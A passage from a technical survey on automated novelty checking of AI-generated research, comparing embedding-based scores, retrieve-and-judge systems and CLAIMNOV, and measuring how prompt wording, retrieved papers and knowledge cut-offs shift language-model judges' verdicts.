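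An RND score is also easy to misread as a probability. If an idea's ND came from the same distribution as its neighbours', every rank would be equally likely and scores would spread evenly from 0 to 100. This makes scores comparable between fields, but it also means that about a tenth of ordinary papers would score above 90. Scores also vary by chance. If F is the true share of neighbours with a smaller ND, the standard deviation of the estimated share is √[F(1 − F)/P], or 5 points on the scale when F = 0.5 and P = 100. The formula assumes that the neighbours are independent, which papers on one topic hardly are, so the real noise is probably larger.

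RND's most serious weakness for checking findings is that it averages the distances to neighboring papers. Suppose the 50 papers nearest to a finding are all at a distance of 0.30, and someone adds an exact copy of the finding to the index. The copy has a distance of 0 and replaces one of the 50, so the mean falls from 0.30 to 49 × 0.30 / 50 = 0.294. The measured density around the finding barely changes, even though the finding is now certainly known.

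Liu and Zhai found that RND fell in 99% of cases when they added an exact copy, but their test counted any fall, however small. When they scattered a quarter of a paper's claims across other papers, it fell in 53% of cases. They also compared putting all of a paper's claims into one earlier paper, which made a near duplicate, with spreading the same claims over many papers. RND was lower with the near duplicate in only 7% of cases, while the nearest-text score was lower in 69%. Many papers also scored exactly 100, the top of RND's scale, against both a moderately unrelated literature and a very remote one, so their scores didn't show which literature they were newer against.

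### Retrieve, re-rank and judge

The distance between two texts' embedding vectors does not show what the texts have in common. The Idea Novelty Checker, a system by Shahid and colleagues, uses embeddings only to narrow a large search to 100 papers. The language model GPT-4o then narrows those to 10.

The checker first generates search queries from the idea's keywords and from titles that a paper on the idea might have. An embedding filter narrows the results to 100 papers, which the checker re-ranks by how well they match the idea's application domain, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. Papers that match on everything come first, then those with the same domain and purpose, then those that share a purpose, mechanism or evaluation method. Finally, the checker compares the idea with the titles and abstracts of the top ten and returns "novel" or "not novel" with an explanation. The prompt for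 this step includes 15 ideas that two of the researchers had already judged, with their reasons.

Shahid and colleagues tested the final step on 32 held-out ideas. The verdict matched the researchers' label for 26 of them, an accuracy of 0.81. Since 19 of the 32 were novel, a program that always answered "novel" would have scored 0.59. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

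κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

The result was κ = 0.59, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.54. Both figures are rough because there were only 32 ideas, and a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 65% to 91%. The same two people labelled these ideas and the examples in the prompt, and one idea generator produced many of the ideas in both sets, so the system had an advantage that it would lack elsewhere.

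Everyone in that test judged from the same ten papers, so it did not measure retrieval. To test retrieval, Shahid and colleagues removed parts of the search and ran it on 58 ideas that were not novel, most of them from published papers.

| Search | Share correctly judged "not novel" |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90% |
| Re-ranking by general relevance | 14% |
| Embedding filter only | 10% |
| Whole-idea search only | 9% |
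| Keyword search only | 5% |

The drop from 90% to 14% is surprisingly large, given that the two lists of ten shared about eight papers on average. The decisive paper may usually have been among the two that changed, or the judge's verdict may have depended heavily on small changes in what it read, which would be more worrying. All 58 ideas were old, so the experiment can't show how many new ideas the full system would have rejected.

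Either way, the check typically fails because a prior source ranks eleventh or lower. The judge then writes a sensible comparison with ten other papers, and nothing in its explanation shows that a source is missing.

*NoveltyScope* (2026), a newer system of this type, does more to check the judge. It retrieves papers for the task as a whole and for each contribution, and checks every passage it quotes against the stored source text. It uses language models in four separate roles. Two argue for a lower and a higher score, a third assigns a score from 1 to 5, and a fourth can ask for one revision. These steps should catch invented quotations and careless scoring, but they cannot make up for a paper that the search did not return.

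### The AI Scientist's search loop

A fixed search can't revise its queries if they use the wrong words. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lets the language model look at the results and try again. Its prompt tells the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty" and gives it access to the search service Semantic Scholar. In each round, the model writes its reasoning and either issues a query or gives a decision. Each query returns the top ten papers with their abstracts. The default limit is ten rounds, so the model sees at most 100 results, and usually fewer distinct papers.

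The model should stop and decide "not novel" once it has found a paper that significantly overlaps with the idea, and "novel" if it has found none "after sufficient searching". The prompt doesn't define "sufficient", so the model may stop after a single query and produce output that looks the same as it would after ten careful rounds.

Some runs end without a decision. This happened for 18 of the 32 ideas that Shahid and colleagues tested, and they say in one place that the system treats such ideas as novel and in another that it treats them as not novel. Liu and colleagues, who ran the original procedure but redirected its search to a fixed set of papers, report that the default is "not novel". Anyone who uses such a loop should record undecided cases separately, because either default counts them as decisions the system never made.

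The AI Scientist's best-known errors come from its literature search. The prompt includes the advice that a query works best if the model can recall a paper's exact name or authors, which favours papers the model already knows. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system on energy-efficient recommendation algorithms and found that it labelled several established ideas as novel, including micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, which means training a model on small portions of the data at a time. They attributed the errors to simple keyword searches. The model had also rated each idea's novelty from 1 to 10 when generating it, but these ratings did not affect what the system did next.

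Even when the prior source is available, the judge may not become less likely to call a paper novel. Liu and Zhai ran the check with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and measured the probability it gave to the answer "novel". Adding an exact copy of the paper to the searchable set lowered that probability for only 70% of papers. A stronger model can reject too much. The one Liu and colleagues used rejected all the disguised copies, but also about half of the ideas that researchers went on to publish. The loop's behaviour thus depends heavily on the model it uses. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that still filters ideas with Semantic Scholar and web access.

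### Claim-by-claim coverage

All the methods so far give one verdict on a whole text. CLAIMNOV scores each claim first and combines the results afterwards.

GPT-4o-mini, the small model that splits the proposal into claims, also labels each one as a problem (a new question or setting), methodology, resource (such as a dataset) or result. It does the same for the abstract of every paper in the reference set. This step is uncertain. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the model's claims matched human annotators' claims at about 0.58, and two humans matched each other at 0.54.

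For each new claim, CLAIMNOV retrieves the k nearest earlier claims of the same type, with at most one from any paper. It sets k to a fifth of the number of papers that have a claim of that type, but never below 10 or above 40. In a test on disputed papers, the earlier work that a reviewer had named was among the ten nearest results 78% of the time when the search was restricted to one type, and 52% of the time when it was not.

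CLAIMNOV then converts GPT-4o-mini's rating of each pair of claims to a number e = (level − 1)/4.

| Level | Meaning | e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated | 0 |
| 2 | Same topic only | 0.25 |
| 3 | Partial coverage, important details differ | 0.5 |
| 4 | Strong coverage, minor details missing | 0.75 |
| 5 | Full coverage | 1 |

Under the instructions for this comparison, an earlier empirical measurement with a different number, even a larger one, does not by itself cover a new measurement, because the setting or the refined estimate may be new. This rule is reasonable, but it also makes it easier for a familiar effect to count as new when a system reports it with a slightly different size.

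The next step combines the k values for a claim. CLAIMNOV sorts them from highest to lowest and takes a weighted mean in which each value counts half as much as the one before (α = 0.5):

a = (e₁ + αe₂ + α²e₃ + … + αᵏ⁻¹eₖ) / (1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ⁻¹).

This is the claim's coverage, and its novelty is 1 − a. To get a score N for the whole proposal, CLAIMNOV averages the novelty of the claims, with a weight of 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a methodology and 0.1 for a resource. The weights reflect a view about which contributions matter most in AI research. In a finding that consists only of results, they cancel out and N is the plain average. (For full papers, CLAIMNOV also weights each claim by its share of the supporting passages.)

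Suppose one of ten retrieved claims fully covers the new claim and the other nine are unrelated. Then e₁ = 1 and the rest are 0. The denominator is the ten-term sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or about 1.998, so a = 1/1.998 ≈ 0.50. The claim therefore scores about 0.50 for novelty even though an earlier paper contains all of it. A second paper that fully covers the claim would lower its novelty score to 0.25, and a third would lower it to 0.12. The score gets close to 0 only if several papers have made the claim.

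The score also depends on how many claims are retrieved. With a single retrieved claim that fully covers the new one, the novelty is 0. Adding one unrelated claim raises it to 0.33, and adding nine raises it to 0.50. The unrelated claims make the finding look newer even though the prior source hasn't changed.

Liu and colleagues trace a real example, a heavily disguised copy of a published paper on training language models and robots. The original was in the reference set. The proposal had four claims:

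| Claim | Type | Weight | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the distribution of policy changes to keep training stable | Methodology | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| A soft limit on how much the policy changes | Methodology | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Better efficiency and performance than the usual method | Result | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Evaluation on language-model reasoning and robot control | Problem | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The weighted sum is 0.078 + 0.078 + 0.114 + 0.300 = 0.570, and dividing by the total weight of 1.1 gives N = 0.52. Without the last claim, N would be 0.39. That claim only describes where the researchers would test the method, but GPT-4o-mini classed it as a problem, the type with the largest weight, and retrieval found only one earlier claim to compare it with. A partly known paper, in which a reviewer had disputed one contribution, scored 0.71. The copied proposal correctly scores lower than that,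 but 0.52 does not indicate that the whole proposal was already published.

### Why not take the maximum?

The obvious fix is to replace the weighted mean with the largest value of e. A single claim that fully covers the finding would then give a coverage of 1 and a novelty of 0, whatever else the search returned.

A single wrongly high rating can set the maximum. Suppose the small model wrongly assigns level 5 to 2% of pairs, and that these errors are independent. With 10 comparisons, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. With 40 comparisons, it is 55%. A larger reference set, which ought to improve the check, would therefore cause more new claims to fail. A weighted mean is less sensitive to any single rating, whether mistaken or correct.

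Liu and colleagues tried a strict rule in which they asked a strong model about each candidate paper separately and rejected the proposal if any paper appeared to establish its central claim. The rule caught every disguised copy, but it also rejected 57% of the ideas that researchers later published, compared with 1.5% for the normal version.

The mean has another defect that no cut-off can fix. If ten earlier papers each partly cover a claim (level 3), every e is 0.5 and so is the coverage. One complete match and nine unrelated papers give almost exactly the same coverage, even though the claim is old in that case and may be a real advance in a busy area in the first.

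Liu and colleagues found no usable cut-off in pilot tests. Rejecting proposals with N below 0.6 caught 46% of ideas that were already done, but wrongly rejected 30% of the new ones. Rejecting whenever any earlier claim reached level 3 caught 82%, but wrongly rejected 78% of the new ones. A rule that rejected when N was below 0.5 or any earlier claim reached level 4 caught none of the already done ideas in the pilot, although it later caught 349 of the 380 disguised copies. Presumably this is because the claims of a disguised copy match those of its source one by one, unlike the claims of an idea that someone arrived at separately.

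Averaging across a finding's claims can also cause a new claim to be rejected along with known ones. Suppose a search for the invented finding about salty irrigation water and tomatoes retrieves ten claims. Three, from field trials, fully cover the claim about ordinary tomatoes and strongly cover the claim about cherry tomatoes. The other seven are unrelated to both. All ten share only the topic with the claim about offspring. The finding's three claims then have novelty scores of about 0.12, 0.34 and 0.75, which average about 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject the whole finding, including the claim about offspring, which nobody had reported.

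CLAIMNOV therefore leaves the decision to a separate verdict judge, the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge's prompt contains each claim with up to five matched earlier claims and their coverage levels, plus the abstracts of up to eight of the papers, but not N. The judge checks whether any one paper does substantially what the idea proposes, with the same core problem and the same core approach. A paper that covers the core contribution is enough for rejection even if the side claims are new, but covering only a side claim is not enough. For the disguised copy, the judge named the original paper and listed the first three claims as established. It passed the same proposal when the original was missing from the reference set.

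This step can distinguish one complete match from ten partial ones, and a central claim from a minor one, but it also makes the verdict lenient. A version of CLAIMNOV that always retrieved ten claims rejected only one of the nine generated ideas that human annotators considered already done. The question about core problem and approach would also need rewording for findings, since a reported effect may have neither. One could instead ask, for each claim, whether any earlier work reports the same relationship under equivalent conditions.

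### Cost, explanations and named sources

| Method | Work for one finding | What a person can inspect | Prior source named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier text | One search of the index | A distance and the nearest text | Only by assuming it is the nearest text |
| RND | About 100 searches | A rank among the neighbours | No |
| Idea Novelty Checker | Language-model calls to search, re-rank and judge | A written comparison with up to ten papers | Often, in the explanation |
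| The AI Scientist | Up to ten rounds of search and reasoning | The queries and the reasoning | Not required |
| CLAIMNOV | Dozens of small comparisons and one larger call | The closest earlier claims and their coverage levels | Yes, if it rejects |

The embedding methods don't use a language model as a judge, and they return the same score each time if the index and embedding model stay the same. That makes them suitable for sorting thousands of outputs. But the owner of a system whose finding was rejected would struggle to contest an RND score of 35, because it comes with no document to read and dispute.

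A complete claim-by-claim comparison costs much more than its final step, the verdict call. Liu and colleagues report that CLAIMNOV's verdict call costs about 1 cent, compared with 4 cents for the check in CoI-Agent, the system that rejects and regenerates ideas. In a small trial with reference sets of about 180 papers, CLAIMNOV's complete check cost 8.7 cents per accepted idea and CoI-Agent's cost 4.7 cents, because the number of comparisons grows with the reference set. Both cost far less than an hour of a specialist's time.

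The most detailed method can be worse than a simpler one at identifying the prior source. For 160 proposals with a disputed contribution, the paper CLAIMNOV rated highest was the one the reviewer had named in 21% of cases. The paper closest to the whole proposal by embedding similarity was the right one in 37%. Reviewers seem to name work that resembles the paper as a whole, while CLAIMNOV looks for the best match to a single claim and sometimes fails to extract the disputed claim. Liu and colleagues combined the two methods by keeping CLAIMNOV's verdict but taking the named paper from the embedding search. The combination both passed the proposal and named the reviewer's paper in 36% of cases.

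## Setting up a language model as the judge

Using a language model as the judge means choosing a model, writing a prompt, and deciding what the model may read and how it should answer. Developers of AI research systems mostly make these choices ad hoc and rarely test them. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) changed one setting at a time and found that some choices that seem minor change a large share of the verdicts.

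### Ideas with known reviews

To find ideas whose novelty was reasonably clear, Sternlicht and colleagues used submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. They had Claude Opus 4.6 extract passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A PhD student who checked 50 passages blind agreed with the model on 47. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its research area. Low-novelty papers met the reverse conditions. The final set had 154 novel papers and 145 low-novelty ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, without the experimental results, so they were judging ideas rather than findings.

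A second set kept the novel papers but replaced the others with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the research area and wrote each idea in one pass without consulting any literature. Nobody had reviewed these ideas. The researchers assumed that each was less novel than any of the 154 novel papers, an approach they call weak labelling. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a model. The best judge had failed on 25 of these pairs, where wrong labels should be most common, and had got the other five right. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This supports the assumption, but it is one person's opinion, and the style of some abstracts may have revealed which ideas were generated.

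"Novel" here means original enough for a top conference. A routine combination of known methods counts as not novel even if nobody has published it, so the accuracy figures don't directly measure how well a judge recognises a finding that has a prior source. The results on instability are more reliable, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, however the pair is labelled.

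Sternlicht and colleagues tested six judges: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the standard set-up, the judge played the role of a senior reviewer and received a definition of novelty but no earlier papers. It used high reasoning effort where the model supported it.

### The wording of the question

Two of the prompts for comparing pairs were nearly identical. The first said that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. The second only asked which idea was novel. On pairs of human and generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was right 93.5% of the time with the first prompt and 40.9% with the second. Its verdict changed between prompts on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%).

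Mentioning reviewers in the prompt does not always improve accuracy. GPT-5.4 did much worse with another version of the prompt, which said that reviewers had found one idea *more* novel than the other. The table gives accuracy for two of the judges, counting a tie as half right.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4, human pairs | GPT-5.4, human and generated | Opus 4.6, human pairs | Opus 4.6, human and generated |
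|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a definition | 85.4% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| Reviewers judged one novel, the other not | 85.4% | 94.8% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Reviewers judged one more novel | 81.2% | 62.7% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Which is novel? | 78.2% | 45.8% | 75.6% | 86.0% |

Someone who tested GPT-5.4 only on human-written papers would have thought it fairly insensitive to wording.

The first reviewer prompt may do well because it leads the judge to guess which abstract came from an accepted paper. Sternlicht and colleagues tried to rule out style differences by rewriting every idea in the same two-part format. GPT-5.4's gap between the two near-identical prompts grew to 68 points, so style probably doesn't explain all of it, though the judge could still be recognising the kind of content that conferences accept. The prompt would also be misleading in ordinary use, where no reviewer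 has seen either output.

A judge's score also depends on how the prompt defines novelty. The standard prompt told judges not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods, and not to imagine how an idea might become novel if reformulated. When judges assessed human-written ideas one at a time, removing these warnings raised GPT-5.4's score by 10.0 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7. On pairs that included a generated idea, removing them lowered all six judges' scores, which suggests that many of the generated ideas were haphazard combinations.

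### Which way the errors lean

The scores for single ideas are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, novel and not novel. The F1 for a class is 2c / (2c + e), where c is the number of ideas in that class that the judge got right and e is the total number of errors in both classes. Sternlicht and colleagues publish both F1 scores, which together with the sizes of the sets determine how many errors of each kind a judge made. The table gives these counts for the standard prompt and for two dedicated novelty checkers, the Idea Novelty Checker and The AI Scientist's search loop.

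| Checker and model | Low-novelty papers passed (of 145) | Novel papers rejected (of 154) | Generated ideas passed (of 154) | Novel papers rejected in the generated set (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, Opus 4.6 | 32 | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Standard prompt, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 85 | 0 | 84 |
| Idea Novelty Checker, Opus 4.6 | 105 | 11 | 89 | 15 |
| Idea Novelty Checker, GPT-5.4 | 113 | 10 | 117 | 12 |
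| AI Scientist, Opus 4.6 | 83 | 14 | 54 | 15 |
| AI Scientist, GPT-5.4 | 9 | 126 | 0 | 131 |

The judges sometimes reject new ideas as well as accepting old ones. The Idea Novelty Checker accepts far too much as new with either model. The AI Scientist's loop accepts too much with Opus 4.6 but rejects most of the novel papers with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also rejects more than half of the novel papers with the standard prompt, which probably explains why it did better without the warnings.

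The cheapest plain prompt, which used low reasoning effort, beat both dedicated checkers by 8 to 29 points of macro-F1. Judging the 299 human-written ideas with this prompt and Opus 4.6 cost $2.43, compared with $30.11 for the Idea Novelty Checker and $77.91 for The AI Scientist's loop. Four of the researchers had helped build the Idea Novelty Checker, so they had no obvious reason to want it to score poorly.

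Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions of novelty. The Idea Novelty Checker counts a unique combination or a new application as novel, but the labels are based on the judgments of reviewers who often dismissed such work as routine. A plain prompt also provides no earlier papers for a person to inspect, which is a serious drawback for checking findings.

### When retrieved papers mislead the judge

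Giving the judge five retrieved abstracts of related work helped some models and not others. On single human-written ideas, the abstracts raised the scores of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 by about 6 points but made no clear difference to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. The largest significant gain in the main experiments was 16 points, for some judges comparing pairs of ideas. When other models had generated the ideas, the abstracts sometimes made the judge significantly worse.

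Better searching did not solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, unlimited web searches and its highest reasoning effort. On the set with generated ideas, it scored 0.78, which was 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 scored when given five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much.

Retrieval can also change many verdicts even when the overall gain is small. In the set with generated ideas, it reduced GPT-5.4's errors only from 84 to 81. It turned 22 correct verdicts into wrong ones, so it must also have corrected 25. The F1 scores imply that 14 of the 22 were novel papers that the model now rejected and eight were generated ideas that it now passed. Without retrieval, the model had passed none of the generated ideas.

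The researchers read ten of these cases in which all three calls had agreed both with and without retrieval. In some, the judge dismissed a new combination because its parts appeared in earlier papers. One paper joined a tree-based method of comparing probability distributions with a family of mathematical distances called Sobolev metrics. Its reviewers considered the combination new, and the judge initially did too, although it recognized that the parts were old. When given earlier papers on each part, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In other cases, the judge found one closely related paper and treated whatever remained as a minor extension. The judge could make the same mistake with a finding that connects two known effects.

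The judge made the opposite error with a generated idea called ChemoSense, a system for relating taste and smell to images, language, sound and molecular structure. Without retrieval, it dismissed the idea as "a broad composition of known components". After reading five papers on subjects such as predicting smell from molecules and matching recipes to images, it changed its verdict to novel because none of them contained the whole idea.

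The question in the prompt was about originality "in relation to the provided related work", so the judge arguably answered the question it was given, and its verdict of novelty was in effect limited to those papers. It would probably be better to tell the judge that the papers are only a sample and ask it to name any other earlier work. Sternlicht and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

### Single outputs, pairs and repeated calls

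Comparing two outputs can't show that either is new, because both may already be known. Checking whether a finding is new therefore requires a judge that evaluates one output at a time. Pairwise comparisons are useful for ranking outputs or comparing systems, but they have other problems.

Comparing two ideas directly can magnify irrelevant differences between them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran general tests of language models as judges. When they added distracting features to answers, preferences between pairs flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for single scores. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared research questions from GPT-5.5 with those from human researchers. GPT-5.5's questions beat the human ones on non-obviousness 27.2% of the time when judges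 scored them singly, and 49.1% of the time when judges saw them side by side. Sternlicht and colleagues found that pairwise judgments were more stable than single verdicts only when people had written both ideas.

The order of presentation also matters, because some judges favour the first item and others the second. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders. A judge that always picks the first item then gives each idea one win, which counts as a tie. Sternlicht and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tied on 54% of the pairs with a generated idea when they made one call in each order, and on 35% when they made three. With three calls in each order, its accuracy was 39.6% if ties count as wrong and 57.1% if they count as half right, so whether it beats a coin toss depends on the scoring rule.

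Repeating calls helped less when judges assessed ideas one at a time. Using a single call instead of the majority vote of three lowered macro-F1 by at most 4.7 points.

### Asking for a verdict the judge can give

Many novelty checkers ask a language model to grade an idea. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) had seven models grade 277 ideas from ICLR submissions on a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), and compared the results with reviewers' scores. The models mostly chose 3 or 4, and none correctly identified any of the 15 ideas with grade 1, the most important grade for a novelty check. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, also tended to choose middle grades. The best macro-F1 in either test, averaged over the five grades, was about 17 out of 100. Picking grades at random would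 score about 18 or 19, because random picks sometimes land on the extremes.

Asking a model whether earlier work exists seems to work better than asking it how novel something is. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions that published papers had answered and altered each to make an open version. Six current models received the same related papers for both versions, without the paper that answered the original question. Their novelty grades separated studied questions from open ones with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Their estimates of the probability that someone had already studied the question reached an AUROC of 0.84.

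It also helps to demand a definite answer. Zyskind gave models 40 questions from newly accepted papers that appeared after their training. Forced to choose between YES and NO, GPT-6-Astra judged 98% of the questions unstudied. In ordinary written answers, it said so plainly for only 8%. It usually acknowledged that the exact question was open but described earlier work as having done most of it. Among the wordings Zyskind tried, asking "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gap between the two kinds of answer. Anyone who extracts verdicts from free text would therefore record many new questions as partly old. (AI models classified the written answers, but the difference is too large for occasional misclassification to explain it.)

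Across the six models, telling the model to state its judgement first raised the share of answers that clearly called a question open, but only from 52% to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the work sound old. Taking the verdict from a separate YES-or-NO call and writing the explanation around it raised the share to 92%.

### Reasoning effort and layout

More reasoning seems to help a judge little. When Sternlicht and colleagues lowered their judges' reasoning effort, macro-F1 on single ideas fell by at most 7 points, and GPT-5.4's rose by about 6. In Schopf and Färber's test, the best reasoning model scored 17.2 and the best model without built-in reasoning scored 14.6, but another reasoning model scored only 12.3.

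The layout of the output usually made little difference either. Rewriting abstracts as a short statement of purpose and mechanism changed most scores by a few points, but it lowered GPT-5.4's by 8.2 points on the set with generated ideas. Putting all outputs into one layout before comparing scores is safer, especially if the outputs come from different systems.

### What the judge remembers

A judge's training cut-off is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If a test uses papers from before that date, the judge may recognise the paper being tested and count it as prior work. Zyskind found signs of this in Schopf and Färber's ideas, which came from 2022 and 2023. Without search or supplied papers, current models appeared to recognise 72% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel, compared with 33% of those rated least novel. They also described 58% of the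 most novel ideas as already studied, compared with 28% of the least novel. This may be because the best papers had become famous.

A judge can also look better than it is if its training data included the test papers. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), the judge that agreed best with reviewers of ICLR 2024 papers had a training cut-off well after the submission deadline, so it may have seen the papers in training. Sternlicht and colleagues avoided this by using only judges with cut-offs before the ICLR 2026 deadline. Liu and colleagues used judges with cut-offs before March 2026 and took most of their test papers from after that date.

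In ordinary use, a late knowledge cut-off is an advantage, since the judge may recall a prior source that retrieval missed. But its verdict then no longer depends only on the reference set. Zyskind took 40 questions that had already been studied and removed the paper that answered each one from the list. In a separate check, GPT-6-Astra could recall the paper for 26 of the questions. It still classed 24 of those 26 as studied, but only 3 of the other 14. A verdict from memory is useful if the judge names a document that someone can find. If the reference set ends on a past date, the judge's knowledge cut-off should be no later than that date.

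### A stability test before use

Researchers don't need to know which outputs are really new to test whether a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues had the six judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. There was no right answer, so they counted how many of the 154 verdicts changed between prompts. Each change of prompt altered between 13% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. Sonnet 4.5 preferred the stronger model's idea in 38.3% of pairs under one prompt and 66.9% under another, which reversed the conclusion about which model's ideas were more novel.

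Anyone can run the same kind of test on a sample of, say, 100 outputs from the system they want to check. They write three to five reasonable wordings of the same prompt and choose one as the main prompt before looking at any results. They then run every output through each prompt, keeping the model, the supplied papers and the number of calls fixed, and report the share of outputs whose verdict changes, both for each pair of prompts and across the whole set. They can also report whether most changes are from known to new or from new to known.

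Running the same prompt twice shows how much of the variation comes from chance. When Zyskind repeated a prompt, the share of hedged answers differed by 6.7 points. More calls can reduce this noise, but they don't remove the effect of wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models as judges in general, ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions, and the majority verdict differed between the two prompts on several questions.

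The share of verdicts that change between two prompts also gives a minimum error rate. When the prompts disagree on an output, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a share d of the outputs, their average error rate is at least d/2. For GPT-5.4's two near-identical prompts, d was 55.8%, which implies an average error rate of at least 27.9%. The average error rate measured against the labels was 32.8%. With 100 outputs, the estimate of d is fairly rough. If 20 verdicts change, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%.

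Counting changed verdicts is a better test of a judge's stability than comparing averages, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the comparison of the two Claude systems, Opus 4.5 preferred the stronger system's idea in 59.1% of pairs under the standard prompt and 58.4% under one of the reviewer prompts, yet at least a quarter of its individual verdicts changed between the two.

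The test also has to use the outputs that the judge will assess. GPT-5.4 was very erratic on pairs of human and generated ideas, but it was among the steadier judges when both ideas came from models. A steady judge may still be useless, since one that calls everything new would never change its verdict, so the judge also has to be checked on cases with known answers. When the verdict on an output depends on the prompt, a person should review the output along with the conflicting verdicts.

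## How automated scores compare with expert judgements

Several studies have compared automated judges' verdicts with those of experts. Most of these experts rated how new an output seemed to them, as language-processing researchers did for Si and colleagues, without searching for a prior source. The experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study did search for one. Agreement with experts' impressions is useful evidence about an automated judge, but it does not establish that an output is new.

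### Two judges and two experts

Sinhahajari and colleagues built their test, RQ-Bench, from 746 well-cited computer science papers dated January 2025 to April 2026. Language models identified the earlier works that had most influenced each paper and reconstructed its research questions, 1,434 in all. Other models then read the same earlier works and wrote five new questions for each case. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap in the literature.

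The evaluation compared the highest-scoring of the five generated questions with the authors' single question. This gave the generator a large advantage. If a judge scored all six questions at random, without ties, one of the five generated questions would rank first 5/6 of the time, or 83%.

When the judges scored questions separately, ties hid much of this advantage. With Gemini as judge, GPT-5.5's best question won on non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases, tied in 48.4% and lost in 7.1%. When Gemini judged all six questions together, GPT-5.5 won 79.3%, tied 12.4% and lost 8.3%. Almost all the broken ties therefore became wins for the generated questions. Wins would have risen somewhat even with a judge that had no preference, because five of the six questions were generated. With DeepSeek as judge, wins rose only from 43.3% to 53.3%.

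Sinhahajari and colleagues then had two experts compare 50 of the authors' questions with GPT-5.5's best ones, without knowing which was which. The experts used the judges' definition of non-obviousness. The table shows how often each expert and each judge preferred the authors' question or GPT-5.5's in these 50 cases.

| | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
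| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |

The best-of-five rule may explain part of the judges' preference, but it can't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions, since it works against those questions. Expert 2's margin, 28 cases to 19, could easily be chance. The gap between the experts and the judges is much harder to attribute to chance. But it doesn't show that GPT-5.5's questions were old. The authors' questions came from papers in the top tenth of their subfields by citations, and a new question can still fall short of that high standard.

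### Narrow questions

The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow. They read like small changes to one of the background papers, phrased as if they filled a gap in the literature.

Sinhahajari and colleagues used two embedding models to check whether the generated questions were unusually similar to the background papers, as one might then expect, and found that they were less similar than the authors' questions. Where there was one background paper, its average similarity to the authors' question was 0.61 with one model and 0.54 with the other, compared with 0.59 and 0.46 for GPT-5.5's question. A narrow question may score lower than a broad one about a paper's main topic because it adds details of its own. The authors' questions had also been reconstructed partly from gaps in the background papers, which probably raised their similarity.

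The judges preferred GPT-5.5's questions on non-obviousness, but could recognise that they were narrow when asked directly. They rated how closely each question was tied to a single source, from 0 to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, and even the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.17. On the 50 cases the experts had seen, the judges rated the authors' question as broader in 82% and 90% of cases.

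Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that the judges' narrowness ratings align strongly with the experts' views on non-obviousness, because both pointed to the same question in up to 76% of cases. However, always picking the authors' question would have matched the experts more often than either judge's ratings did, agreeing with Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%.

A second experiment gives better evidence that narrowness affects the scores. With a less restrictive prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions, and their source-boundedness fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions. Gemini's ratings also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. Judges thus seem to give credit for specific detail, much as adding conditions to a finding makes it formally new. The experts still preferred the authors' questions, in 62% and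 56% of 50 new comparisons.

### The survey of 6,749 scientists

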